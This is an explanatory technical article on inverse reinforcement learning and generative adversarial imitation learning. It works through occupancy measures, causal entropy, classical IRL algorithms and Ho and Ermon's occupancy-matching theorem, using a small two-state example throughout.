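# Inverse reinforcement learning and generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL)

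## Demonstrations, rewards and occupancy measures

In imitation learning, a program learns a task from recordings of someone or something already doing it. The recordings are called demonstrations, and their source is called the expert, which may be a human driver, a controller trained earlier or a stronger model. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from the demonstrations. This reward assigns a number to each situation and action, chosen so that the expert's behaviour is optimal, or at least likely. Ho and Ermon's *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) introduced GAIL, which trains a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's and uses the classifier's output as the learner's reward.

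IRL aims to explain behaviour and GAIL aims to copy it, but both use the same mathematics. The occupancy measure connects them. It describes how often an agent following a given way of behaving reaches each situation and which actions it takes there.

### States, actions and returns

The usual model is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the environment is in some state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s'|s,a)$. A distribution $p_0(s)$ gives the starting state. The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to contain everything that matters for what follows. For a car, that includes its speed as well as its position, and probably the speeds of the cars around it.

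A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. A reward $r(s,a)$ scores each state-action pair. Ho and Ermon use costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, so they minimise where most authors maximise.

Rewards arrive over time, and a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, sets how much the later ones count. A reward $t$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value. The discounted sum is the return, and a policy's expected return is

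$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[r(s_0,a_0)+\gamma\,r(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^2\,r(s_2,a_2)+\dots\bigr].$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. One can also read $\gamma$ as the probability that the process continues after each step, in which case 10 is the expected number of steps.

Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with a high expected return by trial and error. The agent acts, observes the rewards, and shifts its policy towards the actions that led to higher returns. This requires someone to specify the reward. In a game, the score can serve as the reward, but nobody has a formula for the reward in driving. Syed, Bowling and Schapire point out in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (2008) that it is still usually easy to list what the reward should depend on, such as the car's speed, the positions of other cars and the terrain.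 Good demonstrations are also often plentiful.

### Copying the expert's actions

Behavioural cloning, the simplest use of demonstrations, does not use a reward. It treats each demonstrated state as an input and the expert's action as the correct output, and fits a policy by supervised learning, typically by minimising $-\sum \log \pi(a|s)$ over the demonstrated pairs. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN, which learned to steer a converted van this way. Its small neural network mapped a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels to a steering direction. After about five minutes of training while a person drove at roughly 4 miles per hour, it could drive at up to 20, the van's top speed.

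Pomerleau also saw that the plain version gave the network no examples of returning to the middle of the road, because a competent driver stays there. Once the network drifts slightly, it receives an image unlike any in its training data, steers worse, and drifts further. He therefore shifted and rotated each image in software to produce 14 extra views from off-centre positions, and computed the right steering correction for each. This worked because he knew the camera's geometry, but few tasks have a formula for the right correction. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, identify the general problem as covariate shift, in which the learner's own actions determine which states it meets, and these may differ from the states in the demonstrations. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives a slightly misaligned robot grasp as a current example,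 and warns that a low error on the recorded actions does not guarantee success once the robot acts for itself. In the worst case, the loss can grow with the square of the task's length, since a learner may never recover from a single mistake.

One remedy is to have the expert label the states that the learner reaches. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced an algorithm that does this, DAgger, and tested it on a racing game and Super Mario Bros. DAgger requires an expert who stays available during training. Ho and Ermon instead assume that the learner has a fixed set of recordings and cannot query the expert further, though it can practise in the environment without limit.

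### Inferring what the expert was after

Stuart Russell posed the IRL problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). Control theorists already had a version of it, inverse optimal control, which Osa and colleagues date to work by Kalman in 1964. IRL reverses the usual reinforcement learning problem by inferring a reward from behaviour instead of finding good behaviour for a given reward. Andrew Ng and Russell gave the first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), intending them for teaching machines skills and for finding out what natural systems, such as animals, are optimising. They also found that many different rewards fit the same behaviour, which remains a difficulty for IRL.

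The main reason to learn a reward, and not just a policy, is that a reward can still apply when the environment changes. A policy specifies what to do in one environment, and its actions may be wrong in another even if the goal is the same. Osa and colleagues describe a four-legged robot whose designers learned a cost for footsteps as a function of terrain features. The robot could then use that cost to plan footsteps on new terrain, where a recording of the expert's footsteps would have been of little use.

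People who study human choices also want rewards that transfer to new conditions. A city considering a road toll, for example, wants to know how drivers would reroute, which their present routes don't directly show. But Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, caution that a reward can reproduce today's traffic and still predict the response to a toll badly. A driver's detour might reflect the price, a school deadline or a gap in the GPS record, and a flexible reward model can fit the detour in any of these cases. The hope of transfer is therefore a much better reason to look for the right reward than to trust the one an algorithm returns.

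Many IRL algorithms also require a lot of computation, because they guess a reward, solve a full reinforcement learning problem to see what behaviour it produces, adjust the guess and start over. Noting that researchers often judge the result by the quality of the policy, Ho and Ermon ask why one should do this computation to learn a reward if one only wants the policy. Their answer depends on describing policies differently.

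### Counting visits

A policy's occupancy measure gives, for every state-action pair, the expected discounted number of times the policy visits it:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a \mid \pi).$$

A simple example has two states, A and B, and every episode starts in A. The agent can either "stay" in its current state or "switch" to the other. Both actions are deterministic, and the discount factor is 0.9.

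Suppose the expert switches in A and stays in B. At step 0 it is in A and switches, which contributes $0.9^0 = 1$ to $\rho(A,\text{switch})$. From step 1 onwards it stays in B, which contributes $0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + \dots = 0.9/(1-0.9) = 9$ to $\rho(B,\text{stay})$.

Now take a learner that always stays in B, as the expert does, but switches in A only half the time. The chance that it is still in A at step $t$ is $0.5^t$. Its discounted visits to A therefore come to

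$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}(0.9 \times 0.5)^t = \frac{1}{1-0.45} = 1.818.$$

The two actions share these visits equally, 0.909 each. A step's discount weight doesn't depend on the agent's state, so all discounted visits total 10. The remaining 8.182 come from staying in B.

| State and action | Expert | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | 0.909 |
| A, switch | 1 | 0.909 |
| B, stay | 9 | 8.182 |
| B, switch | 0 | 0 |
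| Total | 10 | 10 |

The occupancy measure always sums to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Some authors, including Tran and colleagues, multiply it by $1-\gamma$ so that it sums to 1 and is a probability distribution. The expert then spends 10% of its discounted time in A and 90% in B.

The table contains a small case of covariate shift. On the expert's states, A makes up a tenth of the visits and the learner errs on half of them, so its error rate is 5%. On the learner's own states, the rate is 0.909 out of 10, or 9.1%, because each time the learner fails to leave A, it is in A again and can fail again. Behavioural cloning measures error on the expert's states, while comparing occupancy measures also counts the learner's extra time in A. This is what Tran and colleagues mean when they write that matching occupancies reproduces how often behaviour occurs over the whole trajectory and not only the next action.

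### Returns as weighted sums

The main use of $\rho$ is that it turns the expected return into a plain sum. The expected reward at step $t$ is the sum over all pairs of $\Pr(s_t=s, a_t=a)\,r(s,a)$. Multiply by $\gamma^t$, add over all steps, and swap the order of the two sums:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s,a_t=a\mid\pi) = \sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a).$$

The occupancy measure converts an average over endless trajectories into an average over one table of state-action pairs, so time no longer appears explicitly. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this conversion as the key to the subject.

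If the reward in the two-state world is 1 for staying in B and 0 for everything else, the expert's expected return is 9 and the learner's is 8.182. Adding a penalty of 1 for switching in A changes the returns to $9 - 1 = 8$ and $8.182 - 0.909 = 7.273$. Once the occupancy measure is known, the expected return under any reward can be calculated with simple arithmetic, without a new simulation. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same expected return under every possible reward, including the expert's unknown reward, so a learner that matches the expert's $\rho$ earns the same expected return as the expert without knowing the reward.

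### Which tables are possible

Not every table of non-negative numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy. An agent can't spend time in a state without having got there. The exact condition, one equation for each state $s$, is

$$\sum_a \rho(s,a) = p_0(s) + \gamma\sum_{u,b}\rho(u,b)\,P(s\mid u,b).$$

These equations, together with $\rho \ge 0$, are usually called the Bellman flow constraints, the name Syed and colleagues use. The variables $u$ and $b$ range over the possible previous states and actions. The left side is the total visits to $s$. The right side adds the starting probability of $s$ to the visits that arrive from the previous step, discounted once for that step. Summing the equations over all states shows that the total over all states equals 1 plus $\gamma$ times itself, so it is $1/(1-\gamma)$.

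The expert's table passes this test. For A, the visits are 1 and the supply is $1 + 0.9 \times 0 = 1$, since the expert never stays in A and never switches back from B. For B, the visits are 9 and the supply is $0 + 0.9 \times (1 + 9) = 9$. A table with 5 on switching in A and 5 on staying in B also sums to 10, but it fails because an agent that leaves A immediately and never returns can't make 5 visits there.

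Syed and colleagues prove that the constraints are sufficient as well as necessary. Every $\rho$ that satisfies them is the occupancy measure of exactly one stationary policy, meaning one that looks only at the current state, and division recovers that policy:

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\rho(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')}.$$

For the learner in state A this gives $0.909/1.818 = 0.5$, as it should. If a policy never reaches a state, the formula divides zero by zero there, and any choice in that state gives the same occupancy measure. For example, an agent that always stays in A has $\rho(A,\text{stay}) = 10$ whatever it would have done in B. The correspondence is therefore one-to-one only for behaviour that can occur.

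Finding the best policy for a known reward is easier when the problem is written in terms of the occupancy measure $\rho$ instead of the policy $\pi$. The expected return and the constraints are both linear in $\rho$, so the problem is a linear program, which fast general-purpose solvers can handle. As a function of $\pi$, the expected return is nonlinear, because changing the policy in one state can alter the chance of reaching all the others.

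Averaging occupancy measures is different from averaging action probabilities. Suppose a coin flip at the start of each episode decides whether to follow the expert or the agent that always stays in A. The average of their occupancy measures is 5 on (A, stay), 0.5 on (A, switch) and 4.5 on (B, stay). This average satisfies the flow constraints because they are linear, so a single stationary policy must produce it. Dividing the occupancy of (A, switch) by the total for A shows that this policy switches in A with probability $0.5/5.5$, or 1/11. Averaging the action probabilities would instead give 1/2, which is the learner in the table. That policy makes only 1.818 visits to A, compared with 5.5 for the mixture. Syed and colleagues use the occupancy-measure construction to replace the randomised mixture of policies that earlier algorithms output with a single stationary policy that has the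 same return.

### Causal entropy and Kullback-Leibler divergence

Two more quantities complete the toolkit. Causal entropy measures how random a policy's actions are over the whole course of its behaviour:

$$H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\bigl(-\log\pi(a_t|s_t)\bigr)\right].$$

An action the policy was certain to take adds nothing to the sum, and less likely actions add more. The sum counts only the randomness in the agent's choices given its current state, not chance events in the environment. In the two-state world, the expert has a causal entropy of 0. The learner chooses between two actions with equal probability at A, so each visit adds $\log 2 = 0.693$ (natural logarithm) before discounting. It makes 1.818 discounted visits, which gives a causal entropy of 1.260.

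IRL needs this because demonstrations usually leave several policies that fit equally well. The maximum entropy principle, which goes back to the physicist E. T. Jaynes in 1957, recommends the most random candidate, on the grounds that anything less random assumes something the data did not show. Ho and Ermon rewrite the entropy as a function of the occupancy measure,

$$\bar H(\rho) = \sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,\bigl[\log\rho(s)-\log\rho(s,a)\bigr]\qquad\text{with}\qquad\rho(s)=\sum_{b}\rho(s,b),$$

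and prove that it is strictly concave over the valid measures, which means that it curves downwards everywhere and can have at most one maximum on any convex set of them. The preference for randomness therefore singles out one policy.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions $p$ and $q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions $p$ and $q$ is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping $p$ and $q$ changes its value, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense, and the order affects what an imitator learns. Suppose half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, and the learner can represent only a single cluster of paths. Osa and colleagues explain that minimising the divergence with the expert's distribution first makes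 the learner average over both clusters, which here would put its path through the obstacle, while putting the learner's distribution first makes it settle on one side. Behavioural cloning by maximum likelihood puts the expert's distribution first.

In the two-state world, the divergence is about 0.095 with the expert first and infinite with the learner first. When both columns of the table are scaled to sum to 1, the expert's share of each pair it visits is 1.1 times the learner's (0.1 against 0.0909, and 0.9 against 0.8182), so the first divergence is $\log 1.1$. The second is infinite because the learner sometimes stays in A and the expert never does.

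## From fitting a reward to matching the expert's occupancy measure

Classical IRL algorithms first infer a reward, then run reinforcement learning on it to get a policy. Many rewards fit the same demonstrations, so each algorithm needs a rule for choosing one. Ho and Ermon later proved that this rule also determines how closely the final policy's occupancy measure has to match the expert's. An algorithm can therefore compare the occupancy measures directly, without inferring a reward.

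### Ng and Russell's linear programme

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell began with the easiest case, a small environment with known dynamics and an expert whose whole policy is available. Let the reward $R(s)$ depend only on the state, and label the actions so that the expert takes $a_1$ everywhere. If $P_a$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$, the vector $(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$ lists the expert's expected return from each state. The expert is optimal exactly when no other action leads, on average, to states with higher returns:

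$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every other action } a.$$

These inequalities are linear in $R$. In the two-state world of the previous section, where the expert switches from A to B and stays there, they reduce to $R(B) \ge R(A)$. A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies them, since it makes every policy optimal.

Ng and Russell therefore look for the reward under which the expert's action beats the best alternative by the largest total margin. They cap the size of the rewards, because otherwise doubling $R$ would double the margin, and they subtract a penalty $\lambda\sum_s |R(s)|$ to favour rewards that are zero in most states. The margin in each of the two states is $0.9\,(R(B)-R(A))$, so the programme maximises

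$$1.8\,(R(B)-R(A)) - \lambda\,(|R(A)|+|R(B)|).$$

With rewards between $-1$ and 1, any $\lambda$ below 1.8 gives $R(B)=1$ and $R(A)=-1$, and any $\lambda$ above 1.8 makes the reward zero everywhere. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) revisits this formulation and analyses how large the penalty can be before the reward becomes zero. It also notes that most later IRL formulations lack the convexity that makes this one easy to solve.

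The assumptions are strong because real demonstrations cover only some states and real experts make mistakes. Ng and Russell gave a version for recorded trajectories, which a lecturer at Brown University (2024) described as an impractical but important first step. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) keeps the linear-programming view but replaces the optimal expert with several imperfect demonstrators, each of which can narrow the set of feasible rewards.

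### Abbeel and Ng: matching features

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave up on finding the true reward and asked only for a policy as good as the expert's. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of $k$ known features, $R(s) = w\cdot\phi(s)$, where each feature lies between 0 and 1 and the absolute weights add up to at most 1. In driving, one feature might indicate a collision and another the right-hand lane. A policy's feature expectations are its expected discounted feature totals:

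$$\mu(\pi) = \sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,\phi(s).$$

The expected return is then $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$. If $\mu(\pi)$ is within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the expert's $\mu_E$, the two returns differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every permitted $w$, so the learner can do without the true weights. To get that close, the algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Compute the feature expectations of some starting policy.
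2. Find the weights, as a vector of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is at most $\varepsilon$.
4. Otherwise, find the optimal policy for those weights by reinforcement learning, add its feature expectations to the list, and go back to step 2.

Step 2 is the same calculation as training a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to separate the expert's point from the learner's points. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the "reward" here as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from all the policies found so far. GAIL later trained such a classifier explicitly.

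Abbeel and Ng tested the method in a highway simulator with 15 features. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nasty" one that hit as many cars as possible. After 30 iterations per style, they picked a policy for each style by inspection, and all five policies reproduced the demonstrated styles. For the nasty driver, the collision feature averaged 0.117 in the demonstration and 0.133 under the learned policy, and its reward weight was positive, though they stress that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights. They used one trajectory per style, whereas by their bound it would take about 19,000 to guarantee, with 15 features and 95% confidence, an error of at most a tenth of the largest possible return.

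The algorithm outputs a set of policies. A designer can pick one of them or combine them by drawing one at random at the start of each episode. In the two-state world, for example, suppose that the demonstrator now leaves A only half the time, which gives 1.818 discounted visits to A and 8.182 to B, and that the features indicate the state. The algorithm starts with a policy that always stays in A, with discounted visits of (10, 0), and then finds one that goes straight to B, with (1, 9). The demonstrator's visits lie on the line between these points, so the algorithm stops and mixes the two policies, staying in A for the whole episode with probability 1/11 and otherwise going straight to B.

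This mixture has the same feature expectations as the demonstrator, and even the same occupancy measure, but it behaves differently. The demonstrator always leaves A eventually, while in one episode out of eleven the mixture never does. Matching an occupancy measure therefore guarantees the same behaviour only among stationary policies.

### Syed and Schapire: a game over rewards

A learner that matches the expert's features does almost as well as the expert and also almost as badly. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, removed this ceiling by assuming that the designer knows the sign of each feature, meaning whether more of it is good or bad. After flipping the bad ones, every weight is at least 0, and the weights sum to 1. The learner then plays a zero-sum game in which an opponent chooses the weights:

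$$v^* = \max_\pi \min_w \; w\cdot\bigl(\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\bigr),$$

where $\pi$ can be a random mixture of policies. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value is the same if the opponent commits to its weights first. The learner can then pick the best policy for those weights, which is at least as good as the expert, so $v^*$ is never negative. It can be positive. If being in B is the only feature, and the demonstrator again dithers in A, a learner that goes straight to B scores 9 against 8.182.

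The algorithm, called MWAL (multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning), finds the optimal policy for the current weights in each round. It then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy falls short of the expert. The number of rounds grows with $\ln k$, compared with $k\ln k$ in Abbeel and Ng's bound, though each round still requires solving a reinforcement learning problem. Setting $\mu_E$ to zero gives a version that needs no expert and maximizes return under the worst-case weights.

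The improvement on the expert comes from knowing the signs of the reward weights, not from the demonstrations. If the designer doesn't know the signs, Syed and Schapire suggest including each feature and its negative, plus a feature that is always zero. The opponent can then put all its weight on the zero feature and hold $v^*$ at 0, so improvement is no longer guaranteed.

### Maximum entropy and the IRL gradient

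Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected that feature matching still leaves a choice among many mixtures of policies. They chose the most random distribution over paths that matches the expert's features. When actions have certain outcomes, this distribution gives a path $\zeta$ with total features $f_\zeta$ the probability

$$P(\zeta\mid\theta) = \frac{e^{\theta\cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta)=\sum_{\zeta'} e^{\theta\cdot f_{\zeta'}},$$

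where $\theta$ holds the reward weights. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a path $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely. An expert's detour is then merely improbable, whereas Ng and Russell's constraints would rule out any reward that made it a mistake.

Fitting $\theta$ means maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations. If $\tilde f$ is their average feature count, the average log-likelihood is $\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \theta\cdot\tilde f - \log Z(\theta)$. The derivative of $\theta\cdot\tilde f$ is $\tilde f$. For the other term,

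$$\nabla\log Z(\theta) = \frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\sum_\zeta f_\zeta\, e^{\theta\cdot f_\zeta} = \sum_\zeta P(\zeta\mid\theta)\,f_\zeta,$$

which is the average feature count of a learner that behaves according to the current reward. Therefore

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \underbrace{\tilde f}_{\text{expert}} - \underbrace{\sum_\zeta P(\zeta\mid\theta)\,f_\zeta}_{\text{learner}}.$$

Each weight rises if the expert's count for that feature is higher than the learner's, and falls if it is lower. At the optimum the feature counts match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies to the resulting policy.

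Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same kind of gradient for any differentiable reward $r_\theta$, such as a neural network. In terms of occupancy measures it reads

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{s,a}\bigl(\rho_E(s,a)-\rho_\theta(s,a)\bigr)\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s,a),$$

where $\rho_\theta$ belongs to the learner's policy under the current reward. If every state-action pair has its own reward parameter, the gradient is simply $\rho_E-\rho_\theta$. With a nonlinear reward the feature-matching justification no longer holds, although Gleave and Toyer report that the method still seems to work well.

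Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, and 22 features described the road types and turns along a route. On 7,403 test trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's, compared with 75.3% for a maximum-margin method and 72.4% for the fastest route, so the gain over the fastest route was modest. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) identifies a Google Maps system as the largest published application of IRL. That system learned 360 million parameters from 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16–24%.

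### Random outcomes and causal entropy

The path formula goes wrong when actions have uncertain outcomes. Gleave and Toyer adapt an example from Ziebart's thesis in which an agent can take a safe two-step route to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise leads to a state worth $-100$. The obvious extension of the formula multiplies each path's weight by the probability of its transitions. This only halves the weight of the path where the shortcut succeeds, equivalent to losing $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ of reward, while the path where it fails has a weight near zero because of the $-100$. If early arrival is worth enough, the formula therefore predicts that the agent will take the shortcut and succeed nearly every time, which no policy can achieve.

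In 2010 Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey replaced the entropy of whole paths with causal entropy. Gleave and Toyer explain that path entropy also includes the randomness of the environment, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain and perhaps risky results. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the two methods are identical when the dynamics are deterministic. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies the maximum entropy principle to large populations of interacting agents.

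### Why every gradient step needs a reinforcement learning run

The recordings supply the expert's half of the gradient once and for all. The learner's half depends on the policy that maximises reward plus causal entropy under the current $\theta$, and that policy changes with every update. Three equations define it:

$$Q(s,a) = r_\theta(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'),$$

$$V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad \pi(a\mid s)=e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}.$$

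Here $Q$ is the value of taking an action and $V$ is the value of being in a state, both including the entropy still to come. The log-sum-exp is a softened version of the maximum over $Q$ used in ordinary planning, and it also gives an action a higher value when it leads to more good options. Because $V$ appears on both sides, an algorithm has to update the states repeatedly until the values converge. It then simulates the policy forwards to get $\rho_\theta$.

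In the two-state world, with the expert that switches from A and stays in B, a reward of zero makes the learner choose every action with probability 1/2. Its visits and the resulting gradient are:

| State and action | Expert | Learner | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | 2.75 | −2.75 |
| A, switch | 1 | 2.75 | −1.75 |
| B, stay | 9 | 2.25 | 6.75 |
| B, switch | 0 | 2.25 | −2.25 |

The gradient lowers the reward for switching out of A, even though the expert does this, because the learner spends too much time in A overall. It lowers the reward for staying in A by more. After a step of size 0.1, solving the equations again gives a new policy that switches out of A 66% of the time and stays in B 81% of the time. Its visits to A fall from 5.5 to 3.1, and the next gradient must be computed from these new visits.

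This is easy with four state-action pairs. In general, one sweep over $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions takes on the order of $|A||S|^2$ operations, according to Rawat and Rust, and the sweeps converge slowly when $\gamma$ is near 1. They find the same computational burden in econometrics, where models of repeated choice use the same softmax formula. Ziebart and colleagues had a known road map but still considered only a fixed class of reasonably good routes to save time. If the dynamics are unknown, the learner has to find its policy by trial and error, so each reward update requires a full reinforcement learning run.

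Guided cost learning, which Finn, Levine and Abbeel introduced in 2016, takes only a few reinforcement learning steps after each reward update instead of running reinforcement learning to completion. It estimates the learner's half of the gradient from trajectories $\tau$ of a sampling policy with distribution $q$, weighting each by $e^{r_\theta(\tau)}/q(\tau)$, where $r_\theta(\tau)$ is its total reward. The weights correct for the difference between the sampling policy and the optimal one, and the reinforcement learning steps keep that difference small. Gleave and Toyer note that the derivation assumes deterministic dynamics and that the published system needed extra techniques, such as drawing some samples from an approximation of the expert.

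### Ho and Ermon's theorem

Ho and Ermon asked what policy comes out at the end of all this if the reward can be any function of state and action. So much freedom invites overfitting, so they added a regulariser $\psi$, a convex function that penalises some rewards more than others. They define $\psi$ on costs, and here it therefore takes $-r$. IRL then chooses the reward

$$\tilde r \in \arg\max_r\Bigl[\sum_{s,a}\rho_E r-\max_\pi\Bigl(\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi r+H(\pi)\Bigr)-\psi(-r)\Bigr].$$

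The bracket is large when the expert earns a high return and no other policy can earn much more, counting entropy as part of the earnings. Reinforcement learning on $\tilde r$, again with the entropy bonus, gives a policy $\tilde\pi$. The theorem identifies that policy without mentioning a reward:

$$\tilde\pi=\arg\min_\pi\; \psi^*(\rho_\pi-\rho_E)-H(\pi).$$

The function $\psi^*$ is the convex conjugate of $\psi$,

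$$\psi^*(x)=\sup_c\Bigl[\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,c(s,a)-\psi(c)\Bigr].$$

With $x=\rho_\pi-\rho_E$, the sum is the amount by which the expert outscores the learner under the reward $-c$. The conjugate is therefore the maximum, over all rewards, of the expert's lead minus the penalty $\psi(c)$. For example, $\psi(c)=\tfrac12\sum c^2$ gives $\psi^*(x)=\tfrac12\sum x^2$, half the squared distance between the occupancy measures. For the two-state learner that switches from A only half the time, this is 0.752. The maximizing reward is $\rho_E-\rho_\pi$, which is 0.818 for staying in B and $-0.909$ for staying in A.

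The proof puts both problems into one function of the learner's occupancy measure and the reward:

$$L(\rho,r)=\sum_{s,a}(\rho_E-\rho)\,r-\psi(-r)-\bar H(\rho).$$

Minimising over $\rho$ for a fixed reward is reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus. IRL then maximises the result over $r$, so it solves $\max_r\min_\rho L$. Maximising over $r$ first, with $\rho$ fixed, turns the reward terms into $\psi^*(\rho-\rho_E)$, so $\min_\rho\max_r L$ is the problem on the right-hand side of the theorem.

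It remains to show that the order of minimisation and maximisation doesn't matter. The valid occupancy measures form a closed, bounded and convex set, and $L$ is convex in $\rho$ and concave in $r$. A generalisation of the minimax theorem used in Syed and Schapire's game therefore makes the two values equal. The IRL reward and the occupancy measure that solves the right-hand problem then form a saddle point of $L$, which means that changing only the reward cannot raise $L$ and changing only the occupancy measure cannot lower it. That occupancy measure therefore also minimises $L(\rho,\tilde r)$. Since $\bar H$ is strictly concave, this minimiser is unique, so reinforcement learning finds the same occupancy measure. Each occupancy measure has one stationary policy, so the policies agree too.

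The argument depends on working with $\rho$. Gleave and Toyer point out that the corresponding problem over policies is not convex in general.

### The reward as a dual variable

If $\psi$ is constant, it penalises every reward equally. The conjugate is then infinite whenever the occupancy measures $\rho$ and $\rho_E$ differ at any state-action pair, because the reward there can grow without limit. The learner must therefore maximise the entropy $\bar H(\rho)$ subject to $\rho=\rho_E$ at every state-action pair, so the learned policy reproduces the expert's occupancy measure exactly.

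In optimisation theory, each constraint of such a problem has a dual variable, which acts as a weight on violations of that constraint. Here the dual variable for the constraint on $(s,a)$ is the reward $r(s,a)$. With the right rewards, one can drop the constraints, and a learner that maximises reward plus entropy will still choose $\rho_E$. Dual ascent, a standard way to find such rewards, solves the unconstrained problem with the current rewards, then raises $r(s,a)$ wherever $\rho$ falls short of $\rho_E$ and lowers it wherever $\rho$ exceeds $\rho_E$. This update follows the maximum entropy gradient from the table above, and the computationally demanding inner problem is reinforcement learning.

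On this reading, the rewards computed by the classical algorithms were Lagrange multipliers for an occupancy-matching constraint. These rewards are not unique, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward.

Other regularisers restrict which rewards are available. Let $\psi$ be 0 for rewards in a chosen class and infinite for all others. Then $\psi^*$ is the expert's largest lead under any reward in that class, and different classes lead back to the earlier methods:

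| Permitted rewards | Penalty on the mismatch | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Any function of state and action | 0 if $\rho_\pi=\rho_E$, otherwise infinite | Exact occupancy matching |
| $w\cdot\phi$, any weights | 0 if $\mu(\pi)=\mu_E$, otherwise infinite | Maximum causal entropy IRL with linear rewards |
| $w\cdot\phi$, $w$ of length at most 1 | Distance between $\mu(\pi)$ and $\mu_E$ | Abbeel and Ng, plus entropy |
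| $w\cdot\phi$, weights at least 0 and summing to 1 | Largest shortfall on any one feature | Syed and Schapire, plus entropy |

The third row contains a distance because, among unit vectors, the one pointing from $\mu(\pi)$ to $\mu_E$ gives the expert the largest lead. In the last row, the opponent does best by putting all its weight on the learner's worst feature. The original methods have no entropy term. Multiplying all the permitted rewards by a growing constant recovers these methods, because entropy then matters less and less.

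The theorem also suggests an algorithm that needs less computation. The last two classes each have a simple formula for the best reward against the current policy, so one can alternate between computing that reward and making a single small policy update, without solving the reinforcement learning problem each time. Ho, Gupta and Ermon did this in 2016 and trained neural network policies on tasks with hundreds of observation dimensions.

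The weakness of feature-based methods is that they depend on the choice of features. If no reward in the class defined by those features explains the expert's behavior, the learner can satisfy the objective without imitating the expert. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, Ho and Ermon found that the two feature-based methods they tested did worse than choosing actions at random.

### Finite data and deterministic experts

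Exact matching requires the expert's true occupancy measure, but a finite set of recordings gives only an estimate. In a large environment, the recordings miss almost all state-action pairs, so the estimate for those pairs is zero. A learner that matches this estimate exactly can therefore never visit them, as Ho and Ermon point out, even though the expert may just not have reached them during the recording. For a robot arm with continuous joint angles, this would rule out nearly every posture.

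The estimate may also be impossible to match. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, and in both recordings it happened to lead to the same one. Then no policy can reproduce those visits. Abbeel and Ng acknowledged the corresponding problem for features and, in their full proof, aimed for a small ball around the estimate rather than the estimate itself.

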